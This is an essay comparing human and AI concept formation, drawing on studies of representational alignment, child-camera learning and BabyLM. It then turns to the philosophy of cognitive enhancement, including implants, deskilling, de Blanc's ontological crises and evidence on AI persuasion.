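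These studies favour learning over inherited content, but they don't show that bodies are unimportant. Blind people have touch, hearing, movement and human drives, and they learn from people who can see. The studies don't show how much a learner with none of these could work out from language.

### Which concepts depend most on evolution

The table ranks some concepts by how much they probably depend on evolved design. The ranking is a judgement, because no experiment has compared the concepts on a common scale.

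| Concept | Dependence on evolved design | What evolution mainly supplies | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pain, thirst, sweetness | Very high | Body and drives | High |
| A lasting object | High | Early expectations, possibly trained before birth | High for chicks, moderate for people |
| Approximate quantity | High | A system for comparing amounts | Moderate |
| A face | High for the rough pattern, low for individual faces | A rough template and an interest in faces | Fairly high |
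| A helpful person | Uncertain | Interest in other people, perhaps more | Low |
| Colour | High for how colours look, low for knowledge about colour | Eyes and colour vision | High |
| Exactly 17 | Low | Materials from which counting builds the concept | Fairly high |
| A carburettor or a mortgage | Lowest | General learning machinery and drives | High |

Pain belongs at the top of a ranking of concepts by how much evolution built them, because a small genetic change can remove the experience. People who inherit two faulty copies of the gene SCN9A never feel pain. They can learn that injuries hurt other people, much as blind people learn that bananas are yellow, but many injure themselves badly as children because they don't feel the pain that would make them stop.

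Even concepts too recent for evolution to have shaped directly, such as mortgages, get much of their importance from evolved drives. People fear losing a home partly because they get cold and become attached to places. A learner without those drives could master every rule about mortgages and still have no reason of its own to worry about missing a payment.

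## Do AI systems without that evolution arrive at human concepts?

Suppose Nadia, whose AI assistant remembers her work, later gets an implant that stores her experiences and brings back the relevant ones. When a strange dog growls at her, the implant has to find similar experiences. If it matches experiences the way her brain would have, she will think roughly what she would have thought without it. If it returns memories of other brown things because the dog is brown, she will think something else, even though nobody has changed her brain or her aims.

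If an AI part takes over some of a person's thinking, it will change what the person thinks unless it sorts the world into much the same concepts. Evolution helped shape how brains do this, and AI systems have no such history. A good match wouldn't prove that the person was still the same agent, but a bad one would mean that the enhancement had changed them more than they expected.

### Comparing the concepts of two minds

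Psychologists often study concepts with an odd-one-out task, in which people see three objects and choose the one least like the other two. Suppose 100 people see a strawberry, a banana and a fire engine. Seventy choose the fire engine, which leaves two fruits. Another 25 choose the banana, which leaves two red things, and the remaining five choose the strawberry. The similarity of a pair is the share of people who leave it together. The table compares these people with two imaginary models that have done the same task many times.

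| Pair left together | People | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strawberry and banana | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.25 |
| Strawberry and fire engine | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.70 |
| Banana and fire engine | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

A similarity matrix is a grid of these numbers for every pair of objects. Researchers compare two matrices by calculating the correlation between their entries. The correlation with the people's matrix is 0.96 for Model A and only 0.09 for Model B, which mostly goes by colour. Model A's score is nearly perfect even though a quarter of the people pair things by colour and it hardly ever does, so a high correlation can hide a consistent difference.

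Real studies use many more objects, such as the 1,854 in *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019). The third object in a trio affects which two seem to go together. A tomato and milk go together if the third object is a table, but perhaps not if it is wine, because milk and wine are both drinks. Researchers therefore average over many third objects. Since 1,854 objects form more than a billion possible trios, they collect a few million choices and look for a small set of dimensions, such as "food-related" or "red", that predicts the rest.

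A matrix with one similarity score for each pair of things can't capture every feature of human judgment. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) cites 1977 evidence from the psychologist Amos Tversky that similarity can depend on the direction of comparison. People more readily say that a portrait resembles its sitter than that the sitter resembles the portrait.

### Where models and people agree

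In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) gave the odd-one-out task to GPT-3.5, using written descriptions of the objects, and to Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, using photographs. Each model made about 4.7 million choices, as many as the researchers had from 12,340 people. For each model, 66 dimensions were enough to predict most of what was predictable in its choices, the same number that earlier work had found for people.

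Many of these dimensions had human counterparts. Of Gemini's 66 dimensions, 42 correlated with a human one at more than 0.4, as did 31 of GPT-3.5's. That threshold is lenient, because a correlation of 0.4 means one dimension accounts for only 16 percent of the variation in the other. A clearer result came from using the dimensions to sort 1,112 objects into 18 categories. Sorting was 87 percent accurate with the human dimensions, 83 percent with GPT-3.5's and 78 percent with Gemini's, compared with about 10 percent for guessing.

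Like Model A, the two real models lacked dimensions for some visual features that affected people's choices, such as whether things were red, white, black or tube-shaped. The models also divided things into finer categories than people did, for instance by separating livestock from other animals.

Du and colleagues then compared the dimensions with brain scans of four people looking at photographs. They measured how well the similarities computed from each set of dimensions matched the similarities between patterns of brain activity. Gemini's dimensions did about 85 percent as well as the human ones, and GPT-3.5's about 60 percent. The match was close in regions that respond to faces, bodies and places. Any system that reliably tells a face from a kitchen would match those regions to some extent, so the scans confirm that the models make the same broad distinctions as people but are weaker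 evidence about the finer ones.

### Are large models converging on one picture of the world?

This agreement may arise because brains and machines face the same world. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) argues that AI models represent things in increasingly similar ways as they grow, even when some learn from images and others from text. It suggests that the models are approaching a shared statistical model of reality. One reason may be that fewer ways of representing the world work for thousands of tasks than for one.

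If this is right, human evolution was one route to concepts that any capable learner would reach. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) predicts that if brains share the same representation, larger models should match brain activity better than smaller ones, and models trained on several kinds of data should match it better than models trained on one. The comparison between Gemini and GPT-3.5 fits the second prediction, although the two models differ in many other ways.

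The evidence for convergence has since become less clear. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that the usual measures of similarity give larger models higher scores even when the models' representations are unrelated. Larger models describe each item with more numbers, and when there are many numbers but few items, unrelated descriptions look alike by chance. Larger models also have more layers. Researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the highest score, which tends to rise with the number of comparisons.

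To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the data so that images no longer went with their own captions, and recorded how high the scores could get by chance. They applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 captioned images. The correlation between the language model's ability and the similarity of the two models' overall layouts fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction.

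The models still agreed about close neighbours after the correction. The researchers measured this by taking the ten images that a vision model placed nearest to a given image, and counting how many of their captions were among the ten that a language model placed nearest to that image's caption. Unrelated models would share about 1 percent of neighbours. The correlation between this overlap and the language model's ability stayed near 0.85. So as language models improve, they increasingly agree with vision models about which things are most similar, such as a robin and a sparrow, but there is little evidence that they agree about how far apart dissimilar things are, such as a robin and a teapot.

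Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction can remove evidence of overall convergence because of how it treats the best match between layers, and they regard the question as open. Either way, agreement about neighbours would help Nadia, whose implant mostly needs to find the experiences closest to her present one.

Some of the similarity between models comes from their common design. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models before and after training and found that they were more alike before (0.864) than after (0.612). Untrained networks have learned nothing, so their similarity can't come from converging on reality. The study used one of the measures that Gröger and colleagues found to be inflated, which makes the size of the difference uncertain. Brains don't share the models' design, so similarity that depends on it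 gives no reason to expect models to match people.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests a more modest reading of the hypothesis, that models converge on the structure of whatever produces their data. For most AI models, that source is largely people, who wrote the sentences and chose what to photograph.

### Where their concepts differ

People group things into categories and treat some members as better examples than others. A robin, for instance, is a more typical bird than a penguin. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) looked for both patterns in more than 40 language models, using 1,049 items from 34 categories that psychologists had studied in the 1970s. The models' groupings overlapped substantially with the human categories, scoring about 0.55 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. But within categories, the models mostly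 failed to match the human order of typicality. If a model's internal representations matched that order, "robin" would be closer to "bird" than "penguin" is. For most models, the correlation between an item's closeness to its category name and human typicality ratings was below 0.2.

Shani and colleagues also scored how compactly each grouping summarised the items. The models' groupings always scored better than the human categories, and the researchers conclude that models compress their concepts tightly while people keep detail that helps them reason flexibly. However, the test favours the models because the score penalises spread within each group. The researchers found the models' groupings with a method that minimises that spread, whereas human categories such as "furniture" weren't designed to minimise it.

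The result on typicality may also make models look less human than they are in use, because Shani and colleagues relied on distances between models' internal representations. Du and colleagues found that one vision-language model's odd-one-out choices produced similarities that correlated with people's at 0.70, but the distances between its internal representations correlated at only 0.42. For a text-only model, the two figures were almost the same. Shani and colleagues also couldn't examine leading commercial models, whose internals are not public.

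An AI system can also make the same choice as a person for different reasons. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2024) compared human choices with 20 million simulated choices by VGG-16, an older image-classification network. The similarity matrices derived from the two sets of choices correlated at 0.55. People relied mainly on what things are, such as food or animals, while the network relied more on how things look. Some animals scored low on a network dimension that seemed to stand for animals, while cages and wire mesh scored high.

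Such a network would do well on pictures of zoos and badly on a picture of an empty cage. This matters for replacing part of a brain, because a replacement that relies on different features from the original can pass a long test and still fail when features that usually occur together appear separately. Better training may reduce the problem, since VGG-16 is far behind current systems, and Mahner and colleagues found a weaker bias towards appearance in a newer network trained on images with captions.

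AI systems' concepts differ most from human ones where the concepts involve the body. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, had four models rate about 4,442 words on scales that people had already used. Some scales covered general qualities, such as how exciting a word is. Others covered the senses or movement, such as how much a person experiences a flower through actions of the torso. The researchers tested whether a model's ratings were further from a person's than another person's were. For GPT-4, the best of the four, they detected no such gap on the seven general scales, four of the six sensory scales and two of the five movement scales. The other three models did worse, and none matched people on any sensory or movement scale. Models that had also learned from images came closer to people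 on scales related to vision.

Those models are now old, but the gap has not disappeared. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) tested 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on abstract words such as "justice". The models were asked to list the properties or situations that came to mind for each of 293 nouns. The study sorted the answers by whether they concerned senses and movement, emotions and inner states, social matters, or only word associations, then checked whether models and people used each type for the same words. The best model's average correlation with people was 0.37, while two groups of people would have reached about 0.97. In a second experiment, with different words and a different sorting method, the figures were 0.33 and 0.91.

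The models produced more word associations than people did, and fewer emotions and inner states. They resembled one another more than they resembled people, and larger models were no closer to the human pattern. Language could explain part of the gap in the first experiment, because people answered about German nouns and the models worked from English translations.

When Chlapanis and colleagues instead asked the models to rate 751 nouns on 14 scales, such as how strongly a word relates to emotion, the best correlation was 0.76, compared with about 0.89 for people. Larger models did better. So the models have much of the relevant knowledge, but they don't use it as people do unless the question calls for it. An implant like Nadia's would need to match people without such prompting, because people don't usually decide which aspects of a situation to think about before something comes to mind.

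In *The Limits of Learning from Pictures and Text*, Rosenberg, Stadhard and colleagues (2026) found another gap that better prompts did not close. They showed 40 unpublished photographs to 18 vision-language models and collected descriptions of the same scenes from 2,043 people. The 15 tasks included naming the scene and imagining its smells. Three were about possible actions: listing what one could do there, telling a blind person how to walk through, and choosing somewhere to sit. A score of 0 meant a model's answer was as close to people's answers as they were to one another, and 1 meant it was no closer than a description of a different photograph.

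The models came close to people in describing what the photographs showed. On the action tasks they scored about 0.18 worse than on the other tasks. Newer models did better on senses and emotions but showed no clear improvement on actions, though the estimate was uncertain and a modest one is possible. The models wrote about four times as many words as people did, which might have affected a measure based on wording. However, a follow-up experiment indicated that style alone did not explain the problem with actions. The newest models in the study, such as GPT-5-mini, are well behind those of late 2026.

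### Learning from what one child sees and hears

All these models have seen far more text or pictures than any child. To find out how much a learner without evolved design could learn from a child's experience, researchers train networks on video from head cameras worn by children. The main collection, SAYCam, covers three children. Researchers have mostly used the recordings of one child, who wore the camera for about two hours a week between the ages of six and 30 months, for a total of 194 hours of video, according to *Do Blind Spots Matter for Word-Referent Mapping?* (2025).

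In 2024 Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a network on 61 hours of this child's recordings, an experiment that *EgoBabyVLM* (2026) treats as the start of the approach. The network received video frames together with what adults were saying at the time. It learned to give similar representations to a frame and a sentence that occurred together, and different ones to those that didn't. When given a word and four frames from the child's recordings, the trained network picked the matching frame about 62 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. With photographs of objects it had never seen, it was right only about 35 percent of the time.

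So a general learning method without core knowledge of objects or people can learn to connect some words to things from a small part of one child's life. The later test also shows that those concepts were more limited than a child's. A two-year-old who knows the word "ball" can usually recognise a new ball.

Earlier studies depended on hand-written transcripts, mostly for one child. *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning* (2025) used automatic transcription to obtain seven times as much material, which let researchers train and test networks on each of the three children separately. A newer collection, BabyView, has more than 800 hours of recordings from 31 children, but only about 26 hours per child. *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets* (2025) focuses on how children's experience is organised, and proposes that infants can generalise from few objects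 because they repeatedly see the same ones, such as their own cup.

None of these networks is entirely free of evolved design, because they learn from video recorded by a camera worn by a child. *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets* cites eye-tracking studies in which 80 percent of young children's gaze fell within 20 degrees of the centre of the camera's image. The recordings therefore mostly show what the child chose to look at, and a child's interest in faces and hands comes partly from evolution. Parents also tend to name what a child is looking at. The network has no drives of its own, but the child's drives helped determine what it learns from.

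The BabyLM competition addresses a similar question about language. Since 2023, researchers have competed to train the best language model on at most 10 million or 100 million words. The larger limit is roughly what a child has heard by the early teens, while commercial models learn from trillions of words (*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, 2026). On the competition's tests, the best entries in the first round outperformed some models trained on trillions of words. The call for the fourth round, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026), adds Dutch and Chinese to English.

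The competition's results are better evidence about grammar than about concepts, since many of its tests check whether a model prefers a grammatical sentence to an ungrammatical one. Its training conditions also only partly resemble a child's. *BabyBabelLM* (2025) reports that just 39 percent of the first training texts were of a kind that a child might plausibly hear. It also cites evidence that speech addressed to children doesn't consistently help models learn grammar. Recent rules let models go through the texts ten times, as *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) notes, so a model can process a billion words.

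With so little data, the outcome also depends heavily on assumptions built into the model. *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026) makes this point about a model's architecture, training procedure and starting state. Engineers choose all three, and every year the BabyLM competition rewards the choices that work best. Baum thinks evolution similarly searched for a program that lets the brain learn fast. A good BabyLM entry shows that a learner can do without the human version of that program, though it may still need some other version.

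### What models inherit from people

Language models have read what billions of people wrote about objects, animals, feelings and each other, whereas the chicks that expected a hidden object to stay where it was had no descriptions to learn from. When GPT-3.5 groups almonds with walnuts, it may be repeating a classification that people made with their evolved brains. If so, agreement between models and people is weak evidence that a mind without human evolution would reach human concepts by itself.

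*The One-Word Census* (2026) asked 105 language models to name members of categories and compared their answers with those American students gave around 2004. In the 14 categories with complete human data, at least one student had also given 92 percent of the models' usual answers. But the models' answers were far more uniform. Across 20 categories, the most common answer accounted for 69 percent of the models' answers and 36 percent of the students'. The students were a narrow group, so a wider sample of people would probably have varied even more. Matching the most common human answer is not enough for Nadia's implant, because her own associations may be among the ones that models leave out.

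Someone could reply that the origin of a concept doesn't matter. Nadia learned most of her concepts from other people, and blind people learn a great deal about colour from talking with sighted people. If an AI part uses "chair" and "promise" exactly as Nadia does, it can help her think about chairs and promises wherever it got those concepts. This seems right for familiar cases. If AI systems get their concepts from human text, that undermines the claim that all capable minds converge on the same concepts, but it is a much weaker objection to the claim that an AI system could take over some of a person's ordinary thinking.

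Two rules can give the same answers for everything people have written about and different answers in an unfamiliar case. Human text is also a biased sample of what people know, because people rarely mention what everyone takes for granted. Rosenberg and colleagues checked collections of image captions and found that few captions described what actions a scene allowed. A caption for a picture of a low wall, for example, is unlikely to mention that people could sit on it, because readers can see that for themselves. A model that learns from captions therefore gets little information about some of the things that are most obvious to people because they have bodies.

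Emotional concepts have a similar problem. In the human choices that Du and colleagues analysed, one dimension stood for disgusting things. Gemini had no separate dimension for disgust, but its insect dimension combined the human dimensions for disgust and for animals. The human and Gemini dimensions would agree on most pictures of beetles and flies, but disagree about something slimy that isn't an insect, or an insect that people find beautiful. A person can go by their own reaction, while the model has a category that usually goes along with that reaction. Text can fill many such gaps, because people write about what disgusts them, but it can't record a reaction that nobody has had yet.

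People usually invent a new concept because some difference has started to matter to them, and evolved drives influence what matters. An AI system that forms a concept for something people have never discussed has no human usage to imitate, so it may base the concept on regularities that are useful for prediction but that no person would have cared about.

For moral concepts, the uncertain cases may be the important ones. Nadia's brain and her implant would both classify kicking a dog as cruel. But suppose she must decide whether it is cruel to pause a conscious computer program for a year in the middle of a conversation. With her brain alone, she might imagine the year and feel pity or indifference, while the implant would extend patterns from text about other subjects. Her reaction could be the worse guide, since evolution didn't prepare people for such programs either. But if the implant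 supplies the answer, it also settles what "cruel" will mean to her from then on, and she has no earlier judgment about such a case to show whether her concept has changed.

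## What would enhancement preserve, and what would it overwrite?

An implant could decide for Nadia which new cases count as cruel without changing a single cell of her brain. She would still have her old feelings and habits of judgment, but she would use them less. Other enhancements would weaken, adjust or remove old structure. How much of a person is left after an enhancement depends on which of these happens and on what the affected structure used to do.

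### Four kinds of enhancement

The gentlest kind of enhancement adds a layer, giving the person a new ability while the old structure keeps working. Nadia's implant, for example, brings back memories alongside the ones she recalls unaided. Of the four things evolution supplies (ready-made content, learning machinery, drives and a body), a layer mainly threatens the content. Her early expectations about objects, amounts and faces stay in her brain, but they will guide her less if the implant sorts things differently and she comes to trust it.

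A device can also take over a function, which gives the person's inherited machinery for learning less practice. According to *Ontological deskilling*, a paper about doctors, the usual explanation for fading skills is that people who hand a task to a machine lose chances to repeat it, correct mistakes and consolidate what they know. Children could lose more than adults, because some machinery develops only with the right experience. The monkeys raised without seeing faces never developed the brain regions that normally specialise in faces.

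Retuning adjusts drives and emotions, as some drugs already do. Semaglutide, a diabetes and obesity drug, reduces appetite, and in a small trial published in 2025 it also reduced craving in people with alcohol use disorder. That effect was welcome, but it suggests that drives share mechanisms, so weakening one may weaken others. Drives also influence which differences matter to people, so retuning them could affect which concepts people form later.

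Finally, surgeons could replace parts of the brain. *Radical Enhancement and Perpetual Childhood* (John Danaher, Philosophical Disquisitions, 2014) discusses the philosopher Nicholas Agar's example of a prosthesis that replaces the areas responsible for mathematical ability. Replacing a part risks losing everything it did, including functions nobody knew about.

| Kind | Example | What happens to the old structure | Most at risk |
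|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a layer | An implant that supplies extra memories | It keeps working but may lose influence | Content |
| Taking over a function | An app that plans every route | It stays but weakens without practice | Learning machinery |
| Retuning | A drug that lowers appetite | It works with different settings | Drives |
| Replacing parts | A prosthesis for mathematics | It is gone | The body, and whatever else the part supplied |

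One device can pass through several of these. Nadia's implant begins as a layer. After ten years she rarely tries to remember anything without it, and she is out of practice at doing so. If a surgeon then offers to remove the unused tissue to make room for a better implant, she may feel she has little to lose. The removal would be the only step she couldn't reverse, but most of the change would have happened while her brain was still whole.

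### When constraints disappear

Kaj Sotala argues in *Technology will destroy human nature* that constraints have kept people recognisably human. Evolution fits living things to the stable features of their surroundings. Fish that move into dark caves, for example, eventually lose their sight, because eyes use energy and no longer help. Technology could lift the constraints under which people tell stories, enjoy company and have separate minds. Sotala lists several of these constraints, including people's inability to join minds, edit their own desires, copy the best workers, or hand all their thinking to outside programs.

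Sotala's main illustration is an experiment from 1967. The biologist Sol Spiegelman put RNA from a virus in a dish with the materials it needed to make copies, then repeatedly moved some of the copies to a fresh dish. The RNA no longer had to make a protein coat or infect anything, so the strands that copied fastest took over. Sotala writes that after 74 generations, strands of 4,500 bases had shrunk to about 220, a loss of 95 percent. Popular accounts give the same figures, but Spiegelman's 1967 paper reported a loss of 83 percent after 74 transfers, each of which allowed many rounds of copying. The strands of about 220 bases came from later work.

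An obvious weakness of the analogy is that RNA has no preferences. In a forum discussion of the essay, one reader argued that falling birth rates in rich countries show that people care about much besides reproduction. Another doubted that parents would let their children lose their eyesight to save a few calories a day. The dish was also an extreme environment in which only copying speed mattered, whereas a person with an implant still has to get on with colleagues, bring up children and find worthwhile ways to spend their free time.

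But preferences protect a trait only if the people who hold them are not outnumbered. *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021) gives an example in which a mutation that raises fitness by 0.1 percent takes 9,200 generations to spread from one in 10,000 people to half the population. At 25 years a generation, that is 230,000 years, which gives people plenty of time to notice the change and object. If minds were programs that copied themselves once a day, the same change would take about 25 years.

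Spiegelman's experiment is therefore a reasonable warning about minds that can copy themselves and have to compete, but a poor one about a single person with an implant. Sotala seems to agree. He said that gradually growing a prosthetic neocortex would not be particularly bad, because it would keep most of the constraints in place. By his reasoning, the early steps of the continuity argument are fairly safe, and the danger begins once the person is software.

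Editing one's desires is an exception, because it can change a person without pressure from competitors. Sotala describes someone who turns up their mood slightly on a bad day. This makes the idea of permanent bliss less repellent, so they turn it up again, and each adjustment leaves them less reluctant to make another.

### Asking why evolution didn't do it first

Bostrom and colleagues propose a test for any enhancement, based on an earlier chapter by Bostrom and Sandberg, *The Wisdom of Nature*. If the change would be beneficial, "why have we not already evolved to be that way?" Someone who can't answer should suspect a hidden cost. They describe three kinds of good answer:

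- **Altered tradeoffs.** The brain makes up 2 percent of the body's mass and uses about 20 percent of its energy. More mental activity was expensive when food was scarce, but many people could now afford it.
- **Evolutionary incapacity.** Natural selection could probably never have produced fast silicon chips, however useful they would have been.
- **Value discordance.** Evolution favoured having descendants, while people want other things too. Contraceptives pass the test for this reason.

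The case for some attractive enhancements is weaker. Drugs that let people sleep less save time, but sleep has functions that scientists don't fully understand, so Bostrom and colleagues advise caution. Perfect memory might have a similar problem if forgetting helps people ignore outdated information. Evolution couldn't make memory chips, but if it could have improved memory by other means, we would still need to know why it hadn't.

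The test helps predict whether an enhancement will work, but it was not designed to show whether the same agent will be there afterwards. For example, a drug might make parents worry less about their children. Worry kept children alive among predators and disease, but many children now live in safer places, so altered tradeoffs are a good reason to expect the drug to work. But worry may also make a father leave work early when his daughter sounds odd on the phone. Without it, he might be happier and perfectly healthy but stay at work.

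The value discordance test is also harder to apply when the enhancement changes people's drives. The test is whether a change serves what people value, which depends partly on their drives. A man who has taken the drug may sincerely report that it succeeded by his standards, but the drug has altered those standards.

### Losing interest in one's own past

Agar accepts moderate enhancements, which raise abilities to somewhere within or just beyond the present human range, but opposes radical ones, which go far beyond it. According to Danaher's summary for IEET, a technology ethics institute, Agar argues that memories of our own lives help make us who we are. The brain rebuilds these memories from fragments, using what the person now knows and cares about. He thinks radical enhancement would change that knowledge and those concerns so much that the person might no longer be able, or willing,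 to rebuild the old memories.

The enhanced person would probably still have the facts about their past, perhaps in perfect recordings. Danaher was proud of having cycled 120 kilometres on the morning he wrote. A vastly stronger version of him would find the ride no more memorable than a walk to the shops. Agar claims only that people would be unwise to risk this, not that it is bound to happen.

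He also uses the film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the aliens take over sleeping people, who wake with all their memories but with the aliens' values. The example separates memories from values, which usually go together. Someone counting psychological connections would find thousands of intact memories, but hardly anyone would say that the original agent was still making the decisions.

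Danaher asks why the change couldn't be gradual, with each stage strongly linked to the one before. Agar (2014), in *Letter from Agar to Danaher on latest IEET articles*, replies that dementia is terrible even when it comes on slowly. Agar is right that a slow loss is still a loss. But everyone agrees that dementia is a loss, while the dispute about enhancement is over whether the person loses anything important. Agar answers by appealing to his own values, citing Jane Austen's novels, which he values for what they reveal about human beings, and distinctively human ways of loving people. He doesn't think being a posthuman or a chimpanzee is objectively inferior, but his present values give him no reason to become either. Someone who cares more about understanding physics than about Austen might reasonably decide otherwise.

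Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord compare enhancement with growing up. Children lose their passion for hide-and-seek, but most are later glad they became adults. Agar replies by defining adulthood as the stage when a person can make final plans for their life. People who expect radical enhancement would have to treat their marriages and careers as provisional, like a child's plans, and a series of enhancements could postpone their final plans indefinitely. Danaher objects that this definition alone nearly rules out enhancement. He also thinks the comparison should include death, because someone who would otherwise die has much less to lose. Agar accepts that the risk could be reasonable in that case.

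Brennan (2023), in *Weak transhumanism*, proposes reaching radical enhancement through many moderate enhancements, with long pauses and the right to stop at every stage. To protect people from losing their values, Brennan allows each individual only a moderate change from the abilities they had in early childhood. Later generations start higher because they receive some enhancements before birth or as infants. The proposal resembles the continuity argument, but the radical change happens across a lineage rather than within any one person's life.

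Another reply appeals to choice. *Identification with Change* (2023) discusses the philosopher David DeGrazia's view that any core trait may be altered as long as the person autonomously identifies with the change. This fits Korsgaard's idea that people stay the same agents through changes they bring about themselves. But the victims in Agar's film are entirely at ease with their new values, so approval afterwards can't be enough. The person has to understand and want the change beforehand, with the values they have then. The Uehiro Centre's *Effort, psychological continuity, human enhancement and superintelligence* compares a racist who changes through years of reflection with one who takes a pill. Even if both end up with the same attitudes, the first person's own intentions and deliberations contribute more to the result.

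### When the categories behind a goal disappear

Enhancement could unsettle someone's values by giving them better concepts, even if it left their drives and memories unchanged. Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) studies this problem in machines. An agent's ontology is its model of what the world contains, and its goals refer to things in that model. Suppose a machine has to keep a room at a certain temperature, which its programmers defined by the movement of atoms. If the machine then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, it still has its goal, but the goal no longer has a definite meaning. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis.

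De Blanc works through a small example. A machine models its world as a corridor with four places to stand, and its goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It can step left or right, and it can detect whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five places. De Blanc wrote a program that looks for the translation between the four-place and five-place models that lets each best reproduce the other's predictions. The machine can then give each new place the value of the old place, or mixture of old places, that it matches.

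The table shows the best result from ten runs. The last column extends the example to a different goal, which is to stand second from the left.

| New place | Matching old place | Value if the goal was the right-hand end | Value if the goal was the second place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The original goal is preserved because the machine can detect when it has reached the end of the corridor. The other goal becomes less precise. The new middle place is now rated half as good as the second, although the machine's earlier goals did not include this preference. De Blanc presents the method as a starting point, and it would be far too slow for a realistic model of the world.

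People can face the same difficulty. In Ngo's story, the hero wants to be good to Elena, and then their minds merge. His wish could now mean looking after the joint being, protecting whatever in it came from her, or helping other people who are in love. He didn't have to choose among these while there were two of them, and his earlier wish doesn't settle which to prefer, so whatever the joint being decides will be partly a new goal.

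De Blanc considers defining a machine's goals by what it senses, since its senses stay the same when its theories change. He rejects this for machines because they might learn to manipulate their own sensors, but notes that humans and other animals partly work this way. This is probably one reason people cope with new ideas as well as they do. A burn hurts as much after a physics degree as before, and people don't stop loving their dogs when they learn that species have no sharp boundaries. Evolved drives can keep a person's values steady while their concepts change. When someone adjusts a drive, familiar concepts can also keep their values steady by helping them see what the adjustment has done. An enhancement that changed drives and concepts together would remove both of these safeguards.

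### What happens to skills

Nobody has an implant like Nadia's yet, but researchers have begun to test how well people perform after they lose the help of an AI system. The best-known medical study concerns colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues compared procedures that doctors performed without the software in the three months before and after its introduction. According to Zhou's (2025) summary in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, the 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found adenomas in 28.4 percent of 795 unaided procedures before the software arrived and in 22.4 percent of 648 afterwards.

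The comparison wasn't randomised, and the patients in the two periods differed somewhat. The study also didn't report how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects what they find. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, found no other direct evidence that doctors lose skills after using AI, and noted that seasonal variation could explain part of the fall.

By contrast, a longer study by Okumura and colleagues found no decline in unaided procedures, according to the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling*. The study followed doctors at one centre for three years, using more than 4,700 matched cases. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved, with and without the software, while weaker ones stayed about the same. The research team included people who had developed the software, so independent replication would be valuable. For now, deskilling of the kind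 reported in Poland is plausible but not established.

Experiments on ordinary problem solving are more convincing because they assign people at random. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three, with 1,222 participants in total. In the second, participants worked on 11 fraction problems, and some of them had GPT-5 in a sidebar. Everyone then worked on three more problems without AI. Those who had used it earlier solved 71 percent, compared with 77 percent for the others. A first version of the experiment had found a larger gap, 57 against 74 percent, but a flaw in how it excluded participants probably exaggerated the difference.

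How people used the AI seems to matter. The 61 percent of participants who mostly asked for answers solved 65 percent of the final problems and skipped more, while those who asked for hints did about as well as people with no AI. Participants chose how to use it, so the difference may partly reflect who they were, although the groups had scored similarly on a test beforehand. Liu and colleagues also cite a trial by Bastani and colleagues in which school students who practised mathematics with GPT-4 did worse later without it. A version that acted more like a tutor reduced the harm.

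A 2025 study of writing found something similar. Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues recorded brain activity in 54 people writing essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no help. The ChatGPT users showed the least neural engagement. In the first session, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users could not correctly quote a sentence from the essay they had just written, compared with two of 18 in each of the other groups. Low engagement may only mean that the task had become easier. The failure to remember is more relevant to continuity, because it suggests that writing the essay left fewer traces in the writer.

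### Style, ideas and opinions

AI also makes people's writing more alike. In 2024 Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser asked about 300 people to write very short stories, some of them with ideas from GPT-4. Readers generally preferred the stories written with AI ideas, and the less creative writers gained most, but those stories resembled each other more. Dhruv Agarwal and colleagues reported in 2025 that AI suggestions moved Indian writers towards American styles. Writers can see that their own stories have improved, but they would have to compare many people's stories to notice the loss of variety.

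Opinions can shift in the same way. UNN's *AI can influence public opinion even if its bias is known* reports an experiment in which 2,500 people wrote about issues such as the death penalty with a biased chatbot. Their views moved towards the chatbot's position, and warning them about its bias made no difference. A brief lesson may work better than a warning, since *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that one gave some protection.

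When AI systems argue openly, they now persuade better than experts. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared them with champion debaters, professional canvassers and others in 18,978 conversations. The AI systems were more persuasive even though the experts had prepared and could earn £1,000 bonuses. They were also nearly three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate real money to charity. Their advantage came mainly from supplying more information faster. After coaching, the experts could match an AI system that had to write at human speed and length.

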